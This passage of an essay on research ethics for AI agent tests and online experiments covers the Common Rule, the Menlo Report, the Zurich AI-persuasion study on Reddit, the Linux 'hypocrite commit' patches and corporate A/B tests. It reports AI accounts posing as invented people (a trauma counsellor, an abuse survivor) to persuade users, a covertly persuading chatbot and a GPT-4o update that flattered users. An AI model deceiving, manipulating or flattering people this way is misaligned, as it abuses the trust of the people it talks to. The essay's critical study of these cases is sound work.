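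Like the researchers in these trials, the developer of a booking agent cannot know beforehand who will be involved, because anyone might pick up the phone. But a test of the agent would fail almost every other condition of the exception, since nobody's life depends on the call and the person who answers is conscious and able to refuse. The exception therefore does not legally cover agent tests, though its community consultation may be worth adapting outside medicine.

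American law lets researchers put people at serious risk without their consent in only a few situations. In one of them, it requires public notice beforehand, independent monitoring during the trial and an explanation afterwards. Anthropic and AISI had arranged none of these in advance for the people their agents reached.

### The Menlo Report

Computer security researchers faced the problem of unintentionally affecting bystanders long before AI agents raised it. A study of malicious software, for instance, may involve machines whose owners never hear of the research. In Dittrich and Kenneally's *The Menlo Report* (2012), a working group with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security adapted the Belmont principles to this kind of work.

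The group proposed that reviewers look for activities with "human-harming potential" instead of asking only whether a project has human subjects. It extended the principle of respect for persons to individuals who are "not targets of research yet are impacted". It also added a principle, respect for law and public interest, which calls for legal checks, openness about methods and results, and accountability.

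Researchers following the report begin by listing everyone with a stake in the project. The list can include users, network owners, government agencies, criminals who might exploit the findings and society at large. It can also include companies and other groups, which the Common Rule leaves out. The researchers then assess the benefits and harms for each and plan what to do if something goes wrong, including whom to notify. If they cannot reach everyone affected, they may be able to notify a service provider that can limit the damage, much as AISI notified GitHub.

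One of the report's examples is quite similar to the incidents of 2026. A researcher runs live malware on a private platform to watch how criminals control it, and the malware infects other people's computers despite several layers of protection. The working group would have a board weigh that risk against the benefits of the knowledge and compare it with what users already experience, such as crashes and infections. This second comparison is sensible for a single study, but it sets a low standard in a dangerous environment. If badly supervised agents made nuisance calls and intrusions more common, the next test would look less risky by comparison.

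The report's main weakness is its lack of enforcement. It offers guidance to corporate and independent researchers as well as academics, but none of them has to follow it. In comments on the draft, the privacy group EPIC (2012) objected that non-binding principles give individuals few rights, and urged the department to apply federal privacy laws instead. The final version still recommended no particular means of enforcement.

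### The booking agent, twice

Suppose a university wins a federal grant to measure how well booking agents deal with businesses. The study involves 420,000 contacts, as many as the first stage of the company's rollout.

| The board's question | University study | Company rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Is it research? | Yes, because the team wants findings about agents in general | Open to dispute |
| Are there human subjects? | The users, and the staff who answer if the team analyses what they do | The same people, if the rule applied |
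| Is the institution covered? | Yes, through the grant | No, and the inquiry ends |
| Is the study exempt? | No | Does not arise |
| Is the risk minimal? | Probably for restaurant tables, less clearly for medical appointments | Does not arise |
| Can the board waive consent? | For the users, no; for the staff, perhaps | Does not arise |

The university's users can consent by reading and signing a form when they join. Getting consent from the restaurant staff who answer the phone is harder. If the team records the calls and studies how the staff respond to the agent, the staff are research subjects. The exemption for harmless interventions does not apply, because the staff have not agreed beforehand, and the exemption for surveys and interviews does not cover reserving a table.

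The board might approve calls to restaurants but exclude medical appointments, where a mistaken cancellation could do real damage. It could also waive signatures and have the agent begin each call by naming the university, describing the study in a sentence and asking whether to go on. Some people would hang up, and the team might object that those who stayed would be unusually patient, which would distort the results. The board would then have to apply Belmont's distinction and decide whether disclosure would ruin the study or just make it smaller and more expensive. Even if the board waived consent, privacy statutes might separately require it from the people communicating, according to *The Menlo Report*.

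However, if the team records only whether each booking succeeded, it can argue that the restaurant staff are not research subjects. The staff would then have less protection because the team recorded less about them, even though the restaurant would receive just as many calls and lose just as much from a mistaken booking.

The company avoids all of this by using its own money. Its users accept terms of service, and the company decides what notice to give the staff. The university has to report unexpected problems to its board and get approval before it changes the study, whereas the company can fix, expand or replace its agent immediately without telling anyone outside the company.

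The outcome can also be the same for a company and a university if they work together. The company might run the test and give university researchers only results without names, which the researchers could then analyse without anyone's consent. This division of labour became controversial after Facebook's experiment on users' emotions.

### Should the rule cover companies?

One argument for extending the rule is that a receptionist faces the same risk from a booking agent whether a federal grant or an investor pays for it. The Belmont principles don't depend on the source of funding either. Requiring companies to submit to ethics boards would not be new, since drug and device makers already do. A reviewer with no stake in the launch might also notice problems that the developer's staff missed. In the Philadelphia case, a reviewer might have asked what the agent should do when it came across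 a form.

Delay is a serious objection to requiring review. Under the Common Rule, researchers need approval before they change a study, and agents change every few weeks. Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026), writing about AI in healthcare, find that traditional boards struggle to keep pace, which can cause delays and gaps in risk assessment. The rule allows expedited review of minor changes, and researchers can act without waiting for approval to remove an apparent immediate hazard "to the subject". Read literally, that exception would not cover an urgent repair that protected only bystanders.

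Boards may also lack technical expertise. The *Menlo Report* group warned in 2012 that members who knew little about computing could mistake risky work for exempt or minimal-risk research. A board may invite specialists, but they cannot vote. A company could also set up its own board with one outside member and the rest from its staff, provided that nobody with a conflicting interest in a project helped review it. Such a board would probably understand the technology better, but it would be less independent.

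I think the strongest objection is that the rule selects studies for review more by their form than by their risk. SACHRP concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people in it. The committee was thinking mainly of research on large datasets, which it expected to pass as minimal risk and qualify for a waiver of consent where the rule applied at all. Under the rule, boards should also disregard the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, although they may count the importance of that knowledge as a benefit. A harmless survey that records names may therefore get more scrutiny than an agent with internet access and no designated subjects.

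If Congress removed only the funding limit, companies would have more forms to complete, and many bystanders would still not count as subjects. An extension that helped bystanders would need something like *The Menlo Report*'s broader question about who could be harmed. Eto and colleagues suggest limiting the delay by matching the review to a project's maturity and its potential effect on people. A first trial with 100 users and a later one with 10,000 would then get different scrutiny, as would an agent that reserves tables and one that cancels medical appointments.

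### Changes under way in 2026

The Common Rule's definitions and waiver conditions were unchanged as of June 2026, but HHS is considering a revision. HHS lists the rule among the deregulatory priorities in its regulatory plan for the year, with examples that include clearer terminology, wider exemptions for certain low-risk research and more flexible review of trivial changes to a study. More flexible review would partly address the complaint about delay. Wider exemptions could reduce protection for people who receive an agent's calls, if HHS decided that such calls were low-risk. None of the examples would extend the rule to privately funded tests or to bystanders.

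In *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, Gill (2026) opposes HHS's planned revision and quotes the department's expectation of "a more risk-based application" of the requirements. HHS had not published the proposed text when Gill wrote on 20 September.

Universities have been writing their own guidance. Rutgers University's *AI in Human Subjects Research* (2026) introduces a guide, released in January, to help researchers explain their use of AI to review boards and participants. University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* sets out what the university's review board expects, including on privacy, accuracy and bias, when AI collects data or shapes what participants encounter. This guidance can improve a university's booking study, but a company running the same agent has no duty to follow it.

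## Has ethics review protected unwitting people in online experiments?

Ethics review did little to protect the people affected by two well-known online experiments. At the University of Zurich, a committee advised researchers to follow a forum's rules, but the researchers broke them. At the University of Minnesota, researchers consulted the ethics board only after they had deceived a group of software maintainers, and the board decided that the study had not involved human subjects.

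### AI accounts on r/changemyview

People on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, a Zurich team posted AI-written replies there through accounts that looked like ordinary people's. The Decoder reported a total of 1,783 comments, which earned 137 deltas.

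For each post, the team's software generated 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge picked the best in a knockout contest. A researcher then checked the text for harmful content. The team randomly assigned three versions of the system to posts, and its anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares these versions with human commenters.

| Version | What the AI worked from | Share of replies earning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
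|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post, plus the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as another model guessed them from the poster's last 100 posts and comments | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, using a model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | Not applicable | 3% | 2–3% |

The draft concludes that the AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. That comparison favours the AI, because the human figure averages all direct replies to a post, including careless ones, while each AI reply was the best of 16. In a better test, the researchers compared their system with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in a year, and the personalised version outperformed about 99% of them. But they dropped deleted posts, leaving 478 of the 1,061 they had replied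 to. If people who kept their original opinion were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's measured persuasion rates are too high. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, add that the study did not control for bots, so the AI may sometimes have been persuading other AI systems.

The accounts also made up identities. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. An account arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy claimed to have been a surrogate mother. Honest commenters cannot invent a life story to suit each argument, so the results mix the AI's skill at arguing with the advantage it got from lying.

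In its instructions for profiling posters, the team also falsely told the model that these users had given informed consent and donated their data, so it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy.

### Why the committee's advice did not bind the researchers

Swiss law requires researchers to apply to a cantonal ethics committee before studying disease or how the human body works. Studies that collect only behavioural data usually fall outside that law, and at the University of Zurich a faculty committee reviews them. A university spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the committee had called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform the participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But the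 spokesperson said that the committee's assessments are recommendations with no legal force, and that the researchers themselves are responsible for carrying out the project.

The forum bans undisclosed AI, so the researchers could not run the experiment as designed without breaking the rules, but they went ahead anyway. In their draft, they describe the study as approved by the ethics committee and do not mention the advice about the platform's rules.

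The researchers also changed the study after the review. *META* (2025), by the forum's moderators (the CMV Mod Team), says the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it. The researchers had pointed to a provision for group applications, which lets a team register several studies before settling the details of each.

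The moderators, volunteers who enforce the forum's rules, learned of the experiment in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them as a disclosure step in the approved plan. By then Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 accounts, although the draft reports that no user had ever suggested that AI was writing the comments. The moderators complained to the university and waited for its answer before telling the forum's members in late April. The people who had argued with the accounts therefore heard about the experiment from the moderators weeks after it ended, if they saw the announcement.

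The committee replied that the lead researcher had received a formal warning, but that it had no legal authority to prevent publication. It considered the project's insights important and the risks, "e.g. trauma etc.", minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed, saying in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* that manipulating an online community through deception is not "low risk". Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. Neither measured the damage, but a loss of trust affects the whole forum, and a committee that assessed only the risk to each participant could easily miss it.

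Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Reddit banned all the accounts. The researchers decided not to publish, though their draft was already public and the press had reported its findings.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explained how a committee might have handled the application. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission, much as researchers ask a school's administration before studying its pupils, and a chance for participants to withdraw their data afterwards. Hurst thought the false trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life, but admitted that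 a reviewer might not have predicted that the AI would invent such a person. A committee that reviews only the plan cannot react to what a model writes months later. In this study, that was left to the researchers, who read each comment and posted it.

### What Zurich has changed

In April 2025 the committee promised stricter review and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. Two of its guidance documents, dated September 2025, show how much of that had become written policy.

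Some of the University of Zurich's rules are strict. Its guide for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), requires people in an online study to actively click to agree, and merely continuing does not count as consent. Researchers who collect data covertly must explain the deception immediately afterwards and obtain written consent to use the data. The companion *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025) allows deception only if the expected benefit outweighs it and no other method would work. To follow these rules, the Reddit team would have had to contact each poster and discard the data of anyone who did not agree.

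But neither document tells researchers to consult an online community. The tips do tell them to get a real company's permission before using its name in deceptive advertising material. The guide also still allows group applications, which are valid for up to four years and can leave details open. A change needs a new application only if it turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes", and the researchers decide for themselves whether it does. The moderators had singled out this provision as open to abuse.

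### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

Developers propose changes to the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, by emailing patches for maintainers to review. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether maintainers would notice when a patch that fixed a small bug also opened a security hole. They sent three such patches under false identities. If a maintainer replied that one looked good, they planned to point out the flaw at once and supply a correct version. None of the three entered the kernel.

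Wu and Lu (2020) say in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)* that they did not apply to the university's board beforehand because they did not think they were doing research on people. Others objected when Lu posted a summary on Twitter that November. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference, had already accepted the paper, and its organisers then asked the researchers to consult the board. The board decided that the study was not human-subjects research and was therefore outside its jurisdiction.

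Wu and Lu defended that reading by arguing that they had studied the patching process, not individual behaviour, and had collected no personal information. The argument fits the Common Rule's definition of a human subject, since a maintainer's verdict on a patch is arguably information about the patch rather than the maintainer. But the process consisted of people reading code, and the experiment worked only if those people did not know about it. Wu and Lu conceded that it had wasted the maintainers' time.

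Lack of federal funding, which keeps most companies outside the Common Rule, was probably not the obstacle here. A commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) wrote that a National Science Foundation grant had paid for the work. That would have brought it under the rule if the maintainers had counted as human subjects.

The conference's programme committee later examined the paperwork and concluded that the researchers had given the board too little detail about the experiment (IEEE S&P, 2021). The committee could not agree on whether the maintainers were human subjects, but under the broader approach of *The Menlo Report* it had "no doubt" that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected. It also thought that a controlled experiment on a simulated software project would have taught at least as much with far less potential for harm.

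The maintainers reacted most strongly in April 2021, when the same research group sent them poor-quality patches from a separate project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, took the patches for another trick and banned the university from contributing to the kernel, though the university later confirmed that the group had sent them in good faith. After the ban, developers rechecked the university's earlier work, including 190 patches unrelated to the experiment. According to another comment on LWN, the advisory board thanked 85 developers in its report for helping.

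Some of that work resulted from the maintainers' own mistake about the April patches. Machek (2021) asked in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* whether the Linux community owed the university an apology too. Still, the deception gave maintainers reason to doubt everything the university sent, and checking it took far longer than reading three patches of fewer than five lines each.

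Wu and Lu withdrew the paper on 26 April 2021. They wrote to the conference that they should have consulted the community's leaders first and did not want others to copy their method (Wu and Lu, 2021). The programme committee had been preparing to vote on a retraction. It had found parts of the paper misleading and the experiment unconvincing, since maintainers had rejected the flawed patches for various reasons, not necessarily the planted bugs.

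### How much the two cases reveal about boards

Two scandals are not enough to show how often ethics boards fail. The public heard about these studies because people complained, and a study that a board improves or stops rarely makes the news. The scandals also do not show that boards are worse than other reviewers at catching ethical problems. Four experts reviewed the Minnesota paper for the conference and rated it among the top 5% of submissions. One briefly mentioned a possible ethical concern, but nobody followed it up.

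The conference responded by creating an ethics committee that can reject a paper even if a university board has approved it. Its organisers explained that boards may be completely unfamiliar with some risks in computer security, such as the risks of disclosing a vulnerability. Eto, Miller and Lifson found that boards struggle to keep pace with healthcare AI, which suggests a similar weakness but doesn't show how many harmful online studies pass review.

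The two failures need different remedies. If Zurich's committee could have made approval conditional on following the forum's rules, the study could not have gone ahead on r/changemyview, because the moderators would have refused permission. Binding powers would have made no difference in Minnesota, where the board thought it had nothing to decide. A definition of human subjects that included people whose work or time a study uses would have brought the maintainers within the board's remit, but review could have protected them only if the researchers had applied before sending the patches.

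### Could the researchers have asked first?

The Zurich team told the moderators that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. In its draft, the team argues that earlier persuasion experiments were unrealistic because they used paid participants who knew researchers were watching.

More recent evidence partly supports this argument. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbot conditions. For eight weeks, one chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. It shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, or about 21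 points. A researcher who tested only open persuasion would probably have overestimated the political danger of chatbots, so researchers can learn something from experiments that conceal their purpose.

But Kalla used a chatbot built for the experiment, not an existing forum. With such a design, researchers can ask people to join a study and to accept that they will learn its full purpose only at the end. Such a study would not answer quite the same question as the Reddit study. Kalla's chatbot hid that it was trying to persuade people, whereas posters on r/changemyview had asked for counterarguments and did not know that an AI was writing them. To find out whether AI can go unnoticed in a real community, researchers probably have to deceive someone.

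It is unclear whether the Reddit study's findings justified the deception. Its most intrusive part was profiling people from their posting history. The success rate was 18% with profiling and 17% without it, a difference too small to show that profiling helped. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. That method measures how convincing an argument seems to recruited testers, not whether it changes the original poster's mind, but it involves no unwitting participants.

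The Minnesota researchers had a similar reason for not asking the maintainers. In their apology, reproduced in Greg KH's *Re: An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), they explain that maintainers who knew about the study would have looked out for the flawed patches. One way round this, which appears in their withdrawal letter, is to get approval from the community's leaders. Similarly, when employers send staff fake phishing emails, a senior person approves the exercise without warning all the recipients. This gives someone responsible for the recipients a chance to refuse, although the recipients themselves have not consented.

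The Reddit moderators say they would have refused to allow the study. One told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first, but the moderators would not accept active manipulation of members. Their refusal would have made the study impossible on that forum. But if researchers could treat an expected refusal as a reason not to ask, they could skip consent wherever people were most likely to object.

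One LWN commenter thought the outrage over the kernel patches was overblown, arguing that the same standard would prevent shops from varying their prices to see the effect on sales. René Mayrhofer, one of the researchers who had first complained to the conference, replied that wasting people's time without their consent is also a harm, and that society holds publicly funded academics to a much higher standard than private businesses.

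## Is it wrong to run A/B tests on people who do not know?

Companies routinely run experiments on their users that a university researcher might have to justify to an ethics board. An A/B test is not wrong merely because the people in it don't know about it. If a company may give either version of a product to everyone without asking, giving each version to half of them seems no worse. But this argument fails when one version would be unacceptable on its own, and it is only a weak justification for testing on people who never chose the product.

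### How the tests work

In an A/B test, a company gives randomly chosen groups different versions of a product and records how each group responds. It then checks whether the difference between the groups is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance alone would usually produce (Felten, 2015).

Detecting a small difference between two versions of an agent takes a large test. Suppose one version of a booking agent reserves the right table 90% of the time and another 91%. After 5,000 bookings with each version, the standard error of the difference, or how much it would typically vary by chance, is the square root of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 5,000, or 0.6 percentage points. Analysts usually want a gap of about twice the standard error, so one point is not enough. After 20,000 bookings with each version, the standard error falls to 0.3 points, and a one-point gap is convincing. A company that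 wants a clear answer therefore has a reason to test on more users, which also means the agent will deal with more strangers on their behalf.

According to O'Reilly, the vast majority of business ideas fail to produce positive results. Companies run many tests because trying a change on some customers can reveal a failure before the company commits to it. *Want Your Company to Get Better at Experimentation?* recommends a self-service system that lets companies test hundreds or even thousands of ideas a year. No committee could discuss each of those proposals, so reviewers need a way to separate the few tests that need attention from the many minor ones, such as comparisons of button colours.

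### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feed, the site's stream of friends' posts. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two Cornell University researchers, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in the journal PNAS in June 2014. After an outcry, the journal's editor-in-chief questioned whether the people in the study had properly consented (Verma, 2014, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*).

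The researchers tested whether moods spread between people who are not talking to each other. They ran two experiments side by side. In one, Facebook omitted some posts containing positive words from users' feeds, and in the other, it omitted some containing negative words. Software sorted the posts by their vocabulary, so no researcher read them. Depending on the user, each targeted post had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted on any one viewing, but it stayed visible on the friend's own page. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds omitted a similar proportion of posts at random.

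The effect was very small. When Facebook showed people fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in what they wrote fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it held back negative posts instead, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The researchers could detect such small changes only because each group had around 155,000 people. They also measured only word counts, which may not reflect how people felt.

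A small average effect could come from a tiny change in everyone or from a larger change in a few people who were already unhappy, so it does not prove that nobody was hurt. Facebook drew its subjects from everybody who used the site in English, which may have included such people. On the other hand, Facebook's software was already choosing which posts people saw, and nobody knew how that affected their moods either.

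The paper treated users' acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy, which was required to open an account, as informed consent. That falls well short of the Belmont standard, because nobody in the study was told about it beforehand or had a chance to decline. Cornell's ethics board did not review the project under its programme for protecting research subjects, reasoning that Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Yet the paper credits both Cornell researchers with helping to design the research. If they did, they were doing more than analysing data Facebook already had, which makes the board's reason look weaker.

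Verma accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, and that the rule did not stop academics from using its data. The journal left the paper in place but warned that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics mainly objected that participants had not consented and that no independent body had meaningfully reviewed the study. Facebook and Kramer apologised. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) reports that the reaction surprised the researchers, the journal and the company.

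### LinkedIn's experiments on job contacts

LinkedIn's tests could have had more lasting effects than a week's change in mood. Between 2015 and 2019, the company varied the contacts that its "People You May Know" feature recommended to more than 20 million members. Some versions led members to form more weak ties (connections to people outside their close circle), and others led to fewer. LinkedIn did not tell the members, according to Business Standard's *LinkedIn ran social experiments on over 20 million users for 5 years* (2022).

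Researchers from LinkedIn and three universities later analysed the results and published them in *Science*. During the larger round of tests, in 2019, members made about 2 billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs. Moderately weak ties helped people change jobs the most. A member whose version favoured close contacts may therefore have had a slightly worse chance of finding work and had no way of knowing it.

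Michael Zimmer, who studies data ethics at Marquette University, told the newspaper that companies need to think about such long-term consequences. LinkedIn replied that it had followed its user agreement and privacy policy, and had answered important questions "without any experimentation on members". That claim is hard to reconcile with the study, which depended on LinkedIn having randomly assigned members to different versions. MIT's ethics board approved the academic study, but the researchers were analyzing tests LinkedIn had already run, so the approval did not give members a choice about taking part.

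LinkedIn had to recommend somebody, so treating everyone alike would not have avoided the problem. Large non-randomized studies published in 2017 suggested that strong ties were more useful for finding work. LinkedIn's own data showed the same pattern until the researchers used the random assignment to separate cause from correlation. If the company had relied on correlations like these instead of running experiments, it might have steered all its members towards the less helpful contacts, and probably nobody would have complained.

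### Meyer's defence of A/B tests

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks that this difference in how people react is a mistake. In most industries nobody has to prove that a new product or policy works before introducing it, and Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, doubts that such a requirement would be feasible. The argument for testing runs as follows:

1. A company may give everyone version A without asking them, and it may equally give everyone version B.
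2. It does not know which version is better for them, and its intuition is often wrong. People therefore face an unknown risk whichever version it picks, and they cannot give informed consent to effects that nobody has measured.
3. If the company gives A to half of them and B to the other half, each person gets something that the company could have given them anyway.
4. The comparison shows which version is better, and the people who took part can benefit from the answer.
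5. A low-risk comparison is therefore usually preferable to imposing one untested version on everyone.

Meyer (2015), in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, gives the example of a chief executive who wants employees to save more for retirement. The executive suspects that a letter showing what colleagues of the same age save would encourage them. If every employee gets the letter, the executive will never know whether it caused any later change in savings. Sending it to a random half of the staff would show whether it works, and the other half would get the letter they would have received anyway. Explaining the test to employees in advance would change their behavior and spoil the result.

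The "A/B illusion" is Meyer's term for the tendency to distrust an A/B test more than an untested policy. Meyer's op-ed with Christopher Chabris applies the idea to Facebook itself. In a passage quoted in Collins's *Please experiment on us*, they point out that Facebook's launch gave people a new way to share emotional information "with unknown effects on their moods".

However, people in a secret test do lose some of the protection they have when everybody uses the same version and users can compare experiences, journalists can investigate, and customers can leave together. If only 1% of users have a different version, their complaints look like isolated bad luck. Some of Anthropic's customers noticed the test of its Pro subscription only because the company's web pages contradicted one another. This loss is more a reason to tell people afterwards, which Meyer supports, than to ban A/B tests.

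Meyer also sets limits on this defence that the slogan "A/B illusion" can obscure. The risk must be low, the purpose must be to learn how the company's practice affects the people subject to it, and secrecy must be necessary for a valid result. When people cannot be asked for consent, Meyer wants others with less at stake than the researchers to review the plan first. By these standards, Meyer thinks the Facebook and Cornell researchers should have sought ethics review voluntarily and debriefed their subjects.

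The Facebook study only partly meets the condition about purpose. Meyer argues that it addressed a real dispute about harm, because some earlier research suggested that friends' cheerful posts made people feel inadequate and other research suggested that gloomy posts were depressing. The paper also describes the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are "more engaging", which is a commercial question. In response to the op-ed, law professor Ryan Calo objected that companies sometimes experiment to extract more money from customers. Meyer replied that the defence already excluded such tests, but users who do not know about a test cannot check its purpose.

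### Do people object to the comparison itself?

Psychology researchers disagree about whether people really suffer from an A/B illusion. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each participant read about someone who gave everybody policy A, gave everybody policy B, or ran a randomised experiment to compare the two. The participant rated that one decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

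In one story, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions that prevent infections. On average, participants rated printing the precautions on doctors' badges 3.93 and putting them on posters 4.35, but they rated an experiment comparing the two only 2.74. Healthcare professionals reacted similarly. Across the four studies in which the researchers coded people's explanations, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained about the lack of consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy, even though nobody in the policy stories had consented either.

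The table gives the percentage of participants who called each decision inappropriate in seven other scenarios. The "A plus B" column adds the two policies' percentages.

| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | A plus B | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5 | 8.8 | 24.3 | 21.2 |
| Autonomous vehicles | 11.5 | 19.0 | 30.5 | 28.0 |
| Retirement plans | 19.4 | 19.4 | 38.8 | 36.8 |
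| Recruiting health workers | 9.4 | 9.9 | 19.3 | 16.7 |
| Relieving poverty | 24.0 | 10.7 | 34.7 | 35.0 |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1 | 27.8 | 39.9 | 31.7 |
| Basic income | 20.6 | 18.9 | 39.5 | 21.9 |

The experiment drew more objections than either policy in every scenario, though in the basic income scenario the difference was too small to count. But *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers a simple alternative explanation. Suppose 30% of people cannot eat dairy and a different 30% cannot eat peanuts. A dairy dessert is unacceptable to 30%, and so is a peanut dessert, but an experiment that gives each person one of the two at random is unacceptable to 60%, even if none of them dislike experiments. The table is consistent with this explanation, since the objections to the experiment never clearly exceed the sum of the objections to the two policies.

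Dietvorst and colleagues re-analysed these seven scenarios. They paired ratings of A and B to estimate how each person would have rated the policy they liked less. That policy averaged 3.44 and the experiment 3.48, so the apparent aversion disappeared. In their own six studies, reported in *Critical condition*, people accepted experiments whenever they accepted every policy involved, even if the experiment included deception or unequal outcomes.

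Meyer's team then asked 1,955 people to rate A, B and the experiment together, so each person's least favourite policy was known. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020) reports that people rated the experiment below even their least favourite policy in four of five scenarios, all except autonomous vehicles. About 24% of all participants objected to the experiment without objecting to either policy. But 37% ranked the experiment best of the three, so opinion was more divided than hostile.

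Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis later found the aversion only when they directly repeated an earlier study, according to Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*. They concluded that the effect was "neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied that this conclusion went far beyond the findings, since the long hospital descriptions in the new studies may have made participants less attentive.

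Some people probably dislike experiments themselves, at least in medical settings. But a company that wants to avoid a backlash would do better to start by removing any version that people would reject even without an experiment. These surveys cannot settle whether a test is right, because the participants were judging hypothetical decisions, and a majority can approve of something that harms a minority.

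### Where the defence fails

Meyer's argument assumes that it would be acceptable for the company to release either version to everyone. In one experiment, the dating site OkCupid told pairs of people whom its algorithm rated as poor matches that they suited each other. If it would be wrong to mislead all users this way, it is still wrong to mislead a randomly chosen group, even though fewer people are misled. Meyer recognises the general problem and gives the example of Facebook adjusting its feed to swing an election. In that case, the company should stop the practice rather than measure how well it works.

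Deception also weakens the claim that each person gets only what the company could have given them anyway, because accepting a changing product does not mean agreeing to be lied to. On the risk to vulnerable people, Meyer argues that an untested policy should worry us as much as a test does. That argument is fair when the company has no idea which version is safer, but much less persuasive when staff already suspect that one version will hurt some people and want to find out how many. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* advises health researchers who study sensitive topics or use deception to consider testing on a website they control, where they can ask for consent or debrief people afterwards.

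The defence also depends on the company measuring the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that was too flattering, though users in its A/B tests had seemed to like it. A company that judges versions by clicks, purchases or approval can choose one that is worse for the people who use it.

Bystanders are the hardest case. Meyer limits the argument to a company's continuing users and employees, and excludes "transient passers-by with no ongoing relationship to the company". Users chose the product, may benefit from a better version and can leave if they dislike it. A restaurant that gets a call from an AI booking agent did not choose to deal with the agent, and an improvement that saves the user time may cost the restaurant money.

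The argument could still apply to bystanders if it is acceptable for the company to phone restaurants with either version A or version B. Comparing the two versions would then seem to wrong nobody further. But this doesn't settle whether the company may make the calls at all, or on what terms. Those terms should therefore be the same for every call, whether or not the company is comparing versions.

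### Two versions of the booking agent

Suppose the company splits its first 10,000 users into two equal groups, and each version of the agent makes 210,000 contacts over the two weeks. Whether Meyer's defence covers the test depends on what differs between the versions.

| Difference between the versions | Does the defence cover it? |
|---|---|
| Two layouts of the user's confirmation screen | Yes, since only users see the screen and the risk is low |
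| Two polite greetings, both stating that the caller is an AI | Only if the calls themselves are acceptable |
| One version passes itself off as human | No, because it deceives the people who answer |
| One version reserves two tables and later cancels one | No, because restaurants pay for the user's convenience |
| One version moves medical appointments without checking with the user | No, because a mistake could delay someone's care |

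The version that reserves two tables could easily win the test, because its users would nearly always get a table and the company would record a higher success rate. If one in a hundred of that version's contacts ended in a late cancellation, restaurants would have 2,100 cancelled reservations, but the results would not include those losses unless the company had decided to count them. Without that count, the knowledge that is supposed to justify the A/B test would be only about users.

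Bystanders can also distort the comparison. Suppose a popular restaurant has ten tables left for Friday, and version B phones earlier in the day than version A. B will get more of the tables and look like the better agent. But once every user has B, there will still be only ten tables, and the advantage will disappear. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment changes another person's result. The LinkedIn researchers had to check for it too, since one member's new connections could affect the recommendations others saw.

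A company could deal with both problems by assigning versions to cities instead of individual users, and by recording cancellations, complaints and requests to stop calling. The results would take longer and be less precise because there are fewer cities than users, but they would better reflect what would happen if the company released the agent to everyone.

### What could stand in for an ethics board?

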